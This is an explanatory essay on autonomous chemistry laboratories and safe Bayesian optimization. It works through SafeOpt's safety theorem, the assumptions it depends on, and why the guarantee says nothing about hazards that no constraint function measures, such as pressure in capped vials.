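# Hazards that no constraint function measures in autonomous chemistry

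## Autonomous chemistry and the hazards at issue

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that chooses the next experiment from the results so far. Chemists use them mostly for optimization, which means looking for the temperature, solvent or recipe that gives the most product or the best material. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published example that optimized a chemical reaction to 1988, before such systems were called self-driving laboratories. In that system, a robotic arm moved the samples, a spectrophotometer followed the reactions, and the software raised the yield by changing the reaction time or the amount of one reagent.

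These laboratories differ from ordinary automation because they run in a closed loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for systems in which the machine chooses the experiments, runs them and interprets the results, so that each round determines the next. A robot that works through a chemist's prewritten list of reactions does not qualify, however fast it is.

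### Once round the loop

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide the typical self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, an AI component that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and stores the data. In each cycle, the AI component proposes a set of conditions, such as 70 °C and a certain concentration. The orchestration software turns the proposal into instructions, which robots or pumps carry out. An instrument analyses the output and returns a number. The AI component adds that number to its data, updates its model and proposes the next set of conditions.

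These systems can run with nobody in the room, and often do. Researchers grade their autonomy on a five-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab put most present laboratories at level 3, where the machine runs repeated cycles alone and needs people only for anomalies. At level 4 it also writes its own protocols and revises its hypotheses. Tobias and Wahab knew of no laboratory at level 5, full autonomy. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists five platforms at level 4, including the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab's robots mixing, baking and scanning samples after midnight with no one present. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert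 and tries to fix the problem from bed.

The newest projects give language models part of the planning. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports 10,080 reactions in a robotic laboratory belonging to the company Molecule.one. The model GPT-5.4 proposed the research idea and helped design and analyse the experiments. The work was only "near-autonomous" because chemists chose which proposals to test, corrected the plans, helped prepare reagents and repeated key reactions by hand. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* applies the same label to a later project, in which Google's Gemini 4 and the company's own system worked out a new one-pot process in 31 days.

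Calling people in only for anomalies works if something detects the anomaly. A jammed rack stops the robots, but a capped vial with gas building up inside may give the same readings as its neighbours until the cap fails. Wu and colleagues complain that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, but the faults they have in mind are mechanical, such as a dropped vial or a missing holder, which a person can at least see on camera.

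### How the software chooses

Lee and colleagues find that the most widely adopted method for choosing experiments is Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. The method is attractive because experiments take time and material, and it tends to find good conditions after relatively few of them.

The model is normally a Gaussian process, which gives each untried condition a predicted value and an uncertainty. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, explain the model as a distribution over possible curves. Before any experiment, many curves could describe how yield depends on the conditions. Each result rules out the curves that miss it by more than measurement noise can explain. The remaining curves agree near conditions the robot has already tried and diverge far from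 them, so the uncertainty is small near tried conditions and large elsewhere.

All of this assumes that nearby conditions give similar results. A component of the model called the kernel sets how similar they are expected to be, and over what distance. The longer the kernel's length scale, the more a result at 60 °C affects the model's prediction for 70 °C. The assumption is often reasonable for temperature or concentration.

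Take a search for the best yield over those two variables (the figures are invented). The robot has tried 50 °C with a dilute solution and got 41%, then 60 °C with the same solution and got 55%, then 60 °C at twice the concentration and got 62%. Two candidates are now on the table:

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement over 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
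| 62 °C, same concentration as the best run | 64% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 85 °C, twice that concentration | 58% | 12 points | 3.1 points |

The last column gives expected improvement, a common acquisition function, or rule for scoring candidates. If *f(x)* is the true yield at condition *x* and *y* is the best yield so far, the improvement is *f(x)* − *y* when that is positive and zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this over the model's probability distribution for *f(x)*. The cautious candidate would beat 62% about five times in six, but by less than 3 points on average when it did. The hot, concentrated candidate would beat it only about three times in eight, but by about 8 points on average when it did. So the software picks 85 °C, even though the model predicts a lower yield there.

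The method is meant to do this, since a search that stayed near its best result would miss better conditions elsewhere. But the software therefore has the robot run experiments under conditions about which it has little data, and in this example those conditions happen to be hotter and to involve more reactive material.

### Objectives and constraints

Yield in that example is the objective, the number the search tries to maximize. A constraint requires a quantity to stay on the safe side of a limit, and going further inside the limit brings no added benefit. A constraint function is such a quantity, measured and written as a function of the experimental conditions. An example is the temperature the apparatus actually reaches, which must not pass a set ceiling. Breaking a safety constraint may do much more harm than a poor yield, which wastes one experiment, and a high yield on the same run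 does not make up for the violation.

Constraints on outcomes also differ from limits on settings. A user can forbid the software to request more than 90 °C without needing a model. Quantities that nobody sets directly are harder to limit. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI*, a review of closed-loop reaction optimization, lists pressure as an operating condition alongside temperature and concentration, which is accurate for a reactor with a pressure regulator. In a capped vial, however, the pressure depends on the contents and their temperature, so keeping it under a limit requires measuring or calculating it.

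Ordinary constrained optimization can learn where the bad regions are by running trials that fail. Wakabayashi and Otsuka group "unsafe operation" with peeling films, short-circuited devices and failed analyses as outcomes that call for a constrained method. The grouping is reasonable mathematically, but a laboratory can tolerate a peeled film while it learns and needs to avoid explosions from the start. Safe Bayesian optimization therefore runs only those trials its model certifies as meeting every listed safety constraint.

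In the typical project that Tobias and Wahab describe, researchers specify the variables, some constraints and an objective, then let the laboratory run many rounds, perhaps for weeks or months. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) gives an example of constraints applied outside the optimizer. Its software checks each plan in simulation against the volume a container can hold, the clearances between moving parts, the maximum agitation speed and a table of chemicals that must not be combined. These checks are sensible but finite, and they don't catch a pair of chemicals missing from the table.

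### A robot with capped vials

The example from here on is an imaginary laboratory. A robot doses reagents and solvent into small glass vials, caps them, heats them in a metal block and shakes them. Software varies the reaction conditions to search for the highest yield. The laboratory measures only the yield, by liquid chromatography, and the temperature at the heating block.

Real equipment comes close to this. *Data-Led Suzuki-Miyaura Reaction Optimization* describes a course for postgraduate chemists built around a reaction that uses palladium to join two carbon fragments. An automated platform dosed the ingredients into twenty 8 mL vials, each holding 1 mL of a toluene solution and 1 mL of water, and heated them to 60 °C. About three quarters of each vial was headspace, the gas-filled volume above the liquid.

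Liquid chromatography pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column. The compounds travel at different speeds, so they leave at different times, and a detector records a peak for each one it responds to. Before the reaction, the chemist adds a known amount of a compound that takes no part in it, and the size of the product's peak relative to that compound's peak gives the yield. The yield therefore describes only one substance in the liquid, and only after a sample has been taken. The thermometer in the block continuously measures the temperature of the metal, but the liquid can be hotter than the metal if the reaction gives off heat.

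With these two instruments, the obvious safety constraint is a ceiling on the block temperature. The vials can do harm in ways that neither instrument covers. A hazard channel is a physical route by which an experiment can cause harm, such as gas pressure or a toxic vapour, and four of them matter here:

- A reaction can form a toxic by-product, which escapes when someone, or the robot, opens the vial.
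- Gas from the reaction, or vapour from hot solvent, can raise the pressure in the headspace until the cap or the glass gives way.
- Corrosive liquids and vapours can attack needles, valves and seals over many runs until one of them leaks.
- Leftovers from separate experiments can meet in the same waste bottle and react there, although each was harmless in its own vial.

Tobias and Wahab list toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the primary risks of autonomous chemistry, and they add that the small quantities in these laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. That is reassuring for a single 2 mL vial, but less so for a waste bottle that has been collecting from hundreds of vials, or for a seal exposed to the same acid every night for a month.

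### Why a hazard goes unmeasured

An unmeasured hazard is a hazard channel for which the optimizer has no constraint function, whether or not people know about it. A hazard can go unmeasured in three ways, which need different remedies.

Sometimes nobody knows beforehand that two ingredients are incompatible. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a recent case from the Gemini 4 project. The system planned 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and robots ran it. The expected reaction did not happen. Only after further checks did the chemists find that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. The round was wasted, but after replacing one of them the team got the reaction to work in 37 of 96 attempts. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was in danger. But experienced chemists and a current frontier model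 had both missed the problem, and with other ingredients this kind of incompatibility can produce gas or heat.

A well-known hazard can also be left out because somebody judged it irrelevant, and that judgement may be right when it is made. A chemist considering 2 mL of solvent at 60 °C may reasonably decide that the pressure is not a concern, but the software then selects 85 °C, for the reasons in the table above. The quality of the judgement also depends heavily on who makes it. *Chemist Eye* (2025), which describes a safety-monitoring system from the University of Liverpool, notes that these laboratories often involve engineers and computer scientists who may lack a chemist's background in chemical safety. In the OpenAI project, chemists read the plan in time to make the largest human correction to it, which was to drop the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide. They were concerned that it could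 react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison runs, though OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether they feared for the equipment or for the data.

Other well-known hazards have no practical means of detection. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of risk checks for mobile laboratory robots, gives the example of a vial, a contaminated glove or a small spill in the robot's path. The laser rangefinders and force sensors on such robots cannot detect these. Pressure in the capped vials is also hard to measure. Fitting a pressure gauge to one reactor is routine, but it is much less practical to fit one to every cap on a rack of disposable vials that a robot has to grip, shake and throw away.

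A better sensor would deal with this last kind of omission, and a second chemist reading the plan might catch a hazard that the first one dismissed, but neither would help much with a reaction that nobody has thought of.

Safe Bayesian optimization comes with a safety guarantee, a theorem that, under stated assumptions, all listed constraints hold in every trial with at least a chosen probability. In the laboratory with the capped vials, this could mean a 95% probability that the block temperature stays under its ceiling for the whole campaign. The guarantee does not cover the headspace pressure, the by-products, the seals or the waste bottle, so it could hold even if a vial bursts.

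## What safe Bayesian optimization proves

Most safe Bayesian optimization descends from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Its only kind of safety constraint is that the objective must never fall below a set level. That can work for a medical device, where the patient's comfort may serve as both the objective and the safety measure. It works badly for chemistry, because a reaction can give an excellent yield while it overheats. Drones have a similar problem, because their controllers can follow a path closely on average and still overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to several constraints that are separate from the objective.

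Their theorem is ten years old, but the approach is still in use. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) call SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds the most popular way to decide which trials are safe.

### The problem

Let *a* stand for a set of experimental conditions, such as a temperature and a concentration, and let *f*(*a*) be the yield. The laboratory lists *q* constraints and writes each one as a function *gᵢ*, scaled so that zero is the limit. The problem is then:

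maximize *f*(*a*) subject to *gᵢ*(*a*) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *q*.

Setting every limit at zero is only a convention. If the liquid must not get more than 15 kelvins (K) hotter than the heating block, a difference equal to 15 °C, the constraint function is 15 K minus the actual temperature difference. A value of 11 K means that 11 K of margin remains, and a negative value means that the run broke the limit.

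Nobody knows *f* or the *gᵢ* beforehand. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if researchers knew these functions, they could remove the unsafe conditions from the search. Each trial returns *q* + 1 noisy measurements, one of the yield and one of each constraint function.

The limits apply to every trial, so the software must not find a limit by crossing it. It needs safe conditions to start from, called the initial safe set and written *S*₀, and a way to infer from the conditions it has tried that new ones are safe too. *S*₀ can be a single recipe that a chemist has run many times.

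### How the certified region grows

Suppose the laboratory with the capped vials adds a probe to each vial to measure how far the liquid's temperature rises above the block's. The limit on this rise is 15 K, and the software searches over one variable, the block temperature. All the figures are invented. The robot has run the reaction at 60 °C, which the chemist knew was safe, and the Gaussian process now predicts a margin of 11 K there, with a standard deviation of 1 K.

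SafeOpt first puts a confidence interval around each prediction, extending β standard deviations to either side. With β = 3, the interval for the margin at 60 °C runs from 8 K to 14 K. The lower end is called the lower confidence bound, and at least 8 K of margin remain unless the interval misses the true value. The software does the same for the yield and every other constraint, and in each round it keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the earlier ones. The intervals therefore never widen, so a certified condition stays certified.

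The next step extends safety to temperatures that the robot has not tried. It uses a Lipschitz constant, *L*, which is an upper limit on how steeply a function can change. Suppose the margin can shrink by at most 0.5 K for each degree of block temperature. A margin of 8 K then lasts for at least 16 degrees, so the software certifies every temperature up to 76 °C. In general, it certifies a new condition *a*′ if some certified condition *a* satisfies

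*l*(*a*) − *L* × (distance from *a* to *a*′) ≥ 0,

where *l*(*a*) is the lower confidence bound at *a*. The rule works in both directions, so it also certifies temperatures down to 44 °C. When there are several constraints, a new condition has to pass this test for each of them, though the starting point *a* may differ from one constraint to another.

The software then chooses a trial from two kinds of condition in the certified region. Possible maximizers are conditions that might still give the best yield, because the upper end of their yield interval is at least as high as the highest lower end anywhere in the region. Expanders are conditions, usually near the edge of the region, where a favourable measurement would certify at least one new condition. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions. Early in a campaign, this usually sends the robot to the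 edge, where the data are thinnest.

In the example, the robot might go straight to 76 °C. Suppose that after this run the lower confidence bound at 76 °C is 2 K. That is enough to certify another 4 degrees, up to 80 °C. The certified region keeps growing in smaller steps until the margin at its edge is too small to certify anything further.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization is more likely to try 85 °C if the yield there is uncertain. SafeOpt also favors uncertain conditions, but only inside the certified region. Outside it, uncertainty about the margin prevents a condition from being certified, because a wide interval includes low values.

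The software also cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one. If 110 °C were safe and gave a very high yield, but 90 °C were unsafe, the search would never reach 110 °C. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm's result with the best condition that can be reached safely from *S*₀, which may be worse than the best condition overall.

### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 has a safety clause and an optimality clause. According to the safety clause, with probability at least 1 − δ,

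*gᵢ*(*aₙ*) ≥ 0 for every trial *n* ≥ 1 and every *i* in {1, …, *q*}.

Here *aₙ* is the *n*th trial and δ is a failure probability that the user chooses. The index *i* runs only over the listed constraints. The optimality clause is that the software's recommended condition comes within a chosen accuracy of the best safely reachable one after a finite number of trials. Both clauses hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

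A single probability covers all the trials and all the listed constraints, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% guarantee for the whole campaign. This is much stronger than a similar guarantee for each trial. If each of 100 independent trials had a 98% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 13%.

The proof of the safety clause is short once the intervals are in place. A lemma gives a value of β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true function lies inside its interval at every condition and in every round. When that happens, the lower confidence bounds are correct. The slope limit is correct by assumption, so each newly certified condition is safe if the earlier ones were, and the chain goes back to *S*₀. The lemma's value is

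β = *B* + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where *B* is an upper limit on how irregular the functions are, σ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have supplied about the functions. All the randomness comes from the noise. The reaction itself is fixed, and an adversary could even have picked the constraint functions, provided that they meet the assumptions.

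### What the assumptions require

The initial safe set must contain at least one condition, and all its conditions must satisfy every listed constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues expect the set to come from simulation or from knowledge of the field. In a laboratory, it would probably come from earlier runs of the same reaction. If the chemist wrongly believes a starting condition is safe, the first trial can violate a constraint.

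The measurement noise must average zero and be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve of the stated width. Small random errors in a thermometer normally meet these conditions. A probe that always reads 5 K too low violates the zero-average condition and would make every certified margin 5 K too large. A probe that occasionally loses contact with the liquid and gives a wildly wrong reading can also violate the assumption.

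The third assumption concerns the constant *B*. The kernel, which sets how strongly the model correlates results at nearby conditions, can be pictured as a smooth bump centred on one condition. Adding many such bumps, upright or inverted and of different heights, gives a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function has a norm, a number that is small for gentle functions and large for tall or rapidly varying ones. The theorem assumes that the yield and all the constraint functions belong to this family and have norms no larger than *B*.

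With the usual kernels, the family of functions that the theorem covers does not include functions that jump. *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that the guarantees do not apply to discontinuous constraints, such as a pass/fail result. So if a laboratory recorded only whether each cap had leaked, the theorem would not apply to a constraint function based on that record.

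A bounded norm and a smooth kernel ensure that some limit *L* on the slope exists, but the user also has to supply its value. This is awkward in chemistry because, as a rough rule, reaction rates double with every 10 degrees. Suppose the true temperature rise in the example is 4 K at 60 °C and also doubles every 10 degrees. At 60 °C the rise grows by less than 0.3 K per degree, so setting *L* to 0.5 K per degree would seem careful. At 76 °C the rise is about 12 K, still within the 15 K limit, but it is growing by more than 0.8 K per degree. If the lower confidence bound on the remaining margin is 2 K there, the software certifies 80 °C, where the liquid gets 16 K hotter than the block and breaks the limit even though the probe has worked perfectly throughout.

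Berkenkamp and colleagues recognize that a wrong *L* can lead to unsafe trials, and they offer a version without it that certifies any condition whose own lower confidence bound is at least zero. They prove that the safety guarantee still holds, but they can no longer prove that the search explores the whole reachable region. Safety then depends on whether the confidence intervals are right, which in turn depends on *B*.

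The theorem also assumes that each constraint is a fixed function of the conditions, so the same settings always give the same margin. A new batch of reagent or an ageing heater can change that margin. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* adds time to the kernel, so that measurements count for less as they age. Its algorithm was safer than SafeOpt in tests on synthetic data and performed well in a case study of gas compressors. This approach helps with gradual drift, but a sudden change between two batches is harder to handle.

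### How a listed constraint can still fail

People rarely use the lemma's value of β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced it with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical value tends to be large, and *B* and γ are hard to obtain. Berkenkamp and colleagues themselves used 2 on their drone. In one tuning run, they made 30 test flights without an unsafe setting, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover those flights. They acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole campaign.

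In the vial example, the choice of β changes which temperatures the software certifies. With β = 2, the lower confidence bound at 60 °C is 9 K, and the software certifies temperatures up to 78 °C. With β = 6, the bound is 5 K, and the software certifies temperatures up to 70 °C. With β = 11, the bound is zero, and the robot can only repeat the reaction at 60 °C.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 randomly generated functions with a known norm of 10. They set a safety threshold for each function so that part of its range was unsafe, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. For versions that used a norm, they specified a failure probability of at most 1%. The performance column shows the function's value at the final choice, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's true maximum is 100%.

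| Rule used to judge safety | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set too low (2.5) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise limits only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

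The theorem applies to each function separately, so the worst-function column is the one to judge it by. In the second row, where the norm was set to a quarter of its true value, the average violation rate was still below the permitted 1%, but on one function more than 13% of runs broke the constraint. A laboratory working on one reaction can't know whether that reaction resembles the average function or the worst one.

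With the correct norm there were no violations, as the theorem predicts, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the norm for extra safety left two thirds of the runs stuck, so a cautious user cannot simply enter a very large value.

The user also cannot look up the right upper limit for the norm. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into such a limit. A chemist may have a fair idea of how fast a mixture heats up, but nothing in their training indicates whether the norm is 3 or 30. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on this limit.

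Stenger and colleagues reported in September 2026 that most practical applications still set β to a constant, often 2 or 3. They add that such rules may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. That seems fair, since an optimizer that mostly avoids hot conditions is better than one that ignores heat. But these rules do not provide a 95% guarantee, and a laboratory should not claim that they do.

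The kernel's settings can also cause failures, especially the length scale, which sets how far from a measured point the result still affects predictions. Ordinary Bayesian optimization usually re-estimates these settings as data arrive. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed theirs beforehand, because settings fitted during the search can produce intervals that miss the true function. Many later users do the same. The right settings for a function that nobody has measured are not always clear, and Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which wrong settings led to safety violations.

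### Attempts to repair the guarantee

The last row of the table describes Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which Fiedler and colleagues proposed as a remedy. It decides which conditions are safe without using the Gaussian process. The software starts from the latest raw measurement, subtracts the largest possible measurement error, and assumes that the remaining margin shrinks at the steepest possible slope. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the safe conditions, but a bad model can only waste trials. If the limits on error and slope are both right, safety is certain rather than just probable.

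A chemist can at least discuss these two limits, because the manufacturer may state the probe's largest error, and simulation or physical knowledge may give a limit on the slope. But the slope limit now matters even more. Take the reaction whose temperature rise doubles every 10 degrees, and suppose the probe reads a margin of 11 K at 60 °C with an error of at most 1 K. The true margin is then at least 10 K, and at the assumed 0.5 K per degree this immediately certifies 80 °C, which breaks the limit. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding a valid slope limit is not trivial. LoSBO has also not been proved to explore the reachable region fully, though it explored very well in its designers' tests.

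Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, accept some unsafe trials in exchange for needing no assumption about the constraint function, including its norm, slope or smoothness. After each trial, the software adjusts how cautiously it selects the next one, based on whether the constraint held, so that the fraction of unsafe trials stays below a rate chosen by the user. With noisy measurements, the fraction stays below that rate with a chosen probability, provided that the user can put an upper limit on how often large errors occur.

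The chosen violation rate cannot be zero. At 5%, a campaign of 200 trials may include ten violations. That is acceptable if a violation means a spoiled sample, but not if it means a burst vial. The method suits soft limits, such as a preferred maximum temperature set well below the dangerous one.

Other researchers have kept SafeOpt's structure and worked on its inputs. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) estimate the unknown norm by sampling the function at more and more points, each time computing the smallest norm of any function that passes through all of them. This value never exceeds the true norm and rises towards it at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness. Fitting a curve to the values gives an estimate of where they will level off.

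It is the first such method with a rigorous theory, but it requires noise-free values of the function and a safe way to sample it. Both are available when the function is a computer calculation, such as a computationally demanding control program that someone wants to approximate. A chemist with an unfamiliar reaction has neither, and would need a safety guarantee before sampling the reaction densely over the whole temperature range.

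The noise assumption is easier to relax. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, draw many random examples from a model of the measurement noise and use the largest as a limit on the error. The number of draws determines how confident the user can be in that limit. The method can handle occasional extreme readings and noise that varies with conditions, as long as the noise model includes them. It still assumes that the user knows the norm, and they tested it on synthetic functions and a simulated robot arm.

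*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* tightens the intervals by deriving a smaller error bound for Gaussian noise. With the same data, the software can then certify a larger region as safe. This should mean fewer stuck runs, but it doesn't help if the user's assumptions are wrong.

### Safe optimization in chemical engineering

Chemical engineers have mostly tested these methods on computer models of plants. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) compares four methods on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem. As *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) describes it, a simulated reactor runs continuously and makes two main products, P and E, along with an intermediate and a by-product, G. The optimizer sets the reactor temperature and the feed rate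 of ingredient B to maximize profit, while limiting how much G and unreacted ingredient A the outlet stream contains. Both limits apply to the stream's composition rather than to heat or pressure.

Lee and del Rio Chanona compared SafeOpt, GoOSE, a Gaussian-process method that limits how far each step can move, and a method designed to withstand adversarial disturbances. GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), lets an ordinary optimizer propose a trial and learns about safety only where that is relevant to the proposal, which saves experiments. Lee and del Rio Chanona found strengths and weaknesses in each method. SafeOpt and GoOSE had difficulty with continuous processes because both divide the conditions into a grid. They also list SafeOpt among the methods that cannot handle several safety constraints. That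 is true of the 2015 original, which they cite, but Berkenkamp and colleagues had removed this limitation by 2016.

For comparison, *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) ran ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization on the same simulated reactor. About 91% of its trials met the limits, so roughly two trials in a run of 20 broke a limit. Too much G in a simulated stream hurts nobody, but a similar violation rate would be unacceptable for a constraint that protects people.

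The theorem describes optimization without constraint violations, but even methods called "safe" often only reduce them. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites work in which safe Bayesian optimization cut constraint violations by about 80% when researchers used it to tune an isotope separator. It also describes a case study of a photobioreactor, a vessel for growing organisms with light, in which a method with limited steps converged faster and violated fewer constraints than the alternatives.

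Demonstrations of safe Bayesian optimization on real chemical reactions are hard to find. Stenger and colleagues illustrate a safety constraint with a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical threshold, but the applications they list are drones, rotating drives, a pendulum and walking robots. This is partly because their review covers control and robotics, but the process-engineering studies do not supply the missing bench experiments. Self-driving laboratories do use ordinary Bayesian optimization on real reactions, sometimes with constraints, but that experience provides little evidence about the safety theorem.

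Chemistry also poses practical difficulties that a drone does not. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt's grid impractical beyond about three variables. A reaction search could easily cover five: temperature, time, concentration and the amounts of catalyst and base. At 20 levels each, these make 3.2 million grid points. Fiedler and colleagues also offer a variant of LoSBO that needs no grid, so the number of variables need not rule out safe optimization. Solvent choice is a more fundamental problem, because the Lipschitz rule needs a distance between conditions and a limit on how fast the margin can change over that distance. There is no obvious distance between toluene and dimethyl sulfoxide, as there is between 60 °C and 76 °C.

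## Why the proof says nothing about a hazard left off the list

Every failure described so far involved a constraint that somebody had listed and measured. Even if the laboratory corrects the norm, uses a valid slope limit and has a probe that never misreads, the theorem covers only the temperature rise inside the vials. A vial can still burst from headspace pressure, which nobody listed as a constraint.

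A cautious search may happen to protect against other hazards too. But that protection, where it exists, does not come from the theorem.

### Two laboratories

The argument below is derived here, not taken from a published theorem, and relies only on how the algorithm uses its data. Let *h* be a hazard with no constraint function, in this case the pressure in the headspace. Laboratories A and B run the same reaction with the same software, settings and initial safe set. Their yields, listed constraint functions and measurement noise also behave identically. The only difference is that A's caps hold at any pressure the search could produce, so *h* is harmless everywhere in A, while B's caps fail under some conditions, which make up a dangerous region *D*.

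1. The software has the same information at the start in both laboratories, so it picks the first trial in the same way. If it uses random numbers, each possible first trial has the same probability in both.
2. The first trial returns a yield and a value for each listed constraint. Neither depends on the caps, so the data are the same in both laboratories, apart from noise that follows the same distribution.
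3. The software picks the second trial from those data alone, so the second trial also has the same probabilities in both. The same reasoning covers every later trial until a cap fails.
4. The robot therefore enters *D* with the same probability, *p*, in both laboratories. In A nothing happens when it does. In B a vial bursts.
5. The theorem's assumptions hold equally in both laboratories, and none of them restricts where *D* lies. The theorem is therefore compatible with any *p* from 0 to 1.

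After the first burst, the data in B may differ, because a burst vial gives no usable yield. This does not affect *p*, since the robot has already entered *D*.

Demanding a stricter guarantee, such as a failure probability δ of 0.1% instead of 5%, puts no general bound on *p*. It widens the confidence intervals and slows the search, which may keep a short campaign out of *D*, but in one case it raises the minimum probability of entering *D*. By the theorem's optimality clause, a long enough campaign ends, with probability at least 1 − δ, in a recommendation nearly as good as the best safely reachable condition. If all conditions that good lie in *D*, the robot enters *D*, during the search or when someone runs the recommended recipe, with probability at least 95% under the looser guarantee and at least 99.9% under the stricter one.

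The closest published result concerns robots. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study filters, programs that use a compressed summary of a robot's sensor data to check each action the robot proposes. They prove that a filter must treat two situations alike if their summaries are the same. If an action is safe in one situation and harmful in the other, the filter misjudges it in at least one.

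They tested this with a simulated ball in a maze that had walls and one block, whose position varied. One filter's summary omitted the block, although the camera images showed it. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. In every pair, the filter gave the same answer for both scenes. It still accepted only 1.8% of harmful actions on average, which met its formal target of at most 2%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were harmful only because of the block. The average stayed low because the filter did better with the walls.

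In the maze, Mootz and colleagues largely fixed this by building a second summary from the same images, which cut the 15.3% to 2.9%. They point out that no new summary can recover something the sensors never recorded. The laboratory with the capped vials has this worse problem, because its data contain no pressure readings.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, ran an experiment that is close to a physical version of the two laboratories. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and was supposed to avoid spilling. A camera could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one until rice came out. The researchers used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold that should let through about 12% of spilling motions. With the camera alone, the robot completed the pouring motion in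 14% of trials with a full bottle and 18% with an empty one. With a touch sensor on its finger as well, it completed the motion in 14% of trials with a full bottle and 60% with an empty one.

The camera-only robot was cautious with both bottles, but it also refused most of the harmless pours. It could be cautious only because spilling was on the list of hazards and the researchers had examples of it. A laboratory that has never listed bursting cannot set a threshold for it.

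### Where the argument fails

The argument requires the two laboratories to return the same data, and they may not. For example, a cap might leak before it bursts, which would let solvent escape and change the yield. A side reaction that makes gas may also release heat, and the limit on temperature rise could then stop the search before the pressure gets dangerous. Such accidental protection is probably common in chemistry, because one cause often has several effects.

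It is not dependable, however. The software treats a changed yield only as information about yield. If the leak lowers the yield, the search will tend to move away, but losing solvent also concentrates the mixture, which may raise the yield and lead the search to run more trials under similar conditions. The signal can also be too weak. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The camera could often see the wax melting, but by their estimate its images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheated, compared with 80% for an infrared camera. The safety filter that used the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter that also had infrared images lifted it every time.

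The argument can also fail when outside knowledge ties *h* to something on the list. Suppose a chemist calculates that, with this solvent and this amount of liquid, the pressure stays within the vial's rating at any block temperature below 68 °C, and so sets a ceiling of 65 °C. Every condition at or below the ceiling is then safe for *h* as well, so the search cannot enter *D*. This protection comes from the chemist's calculation and lasts only as long as the calculation applies. If the software is also allowed to change the solvent, someone has to repeat the calculation for each one.

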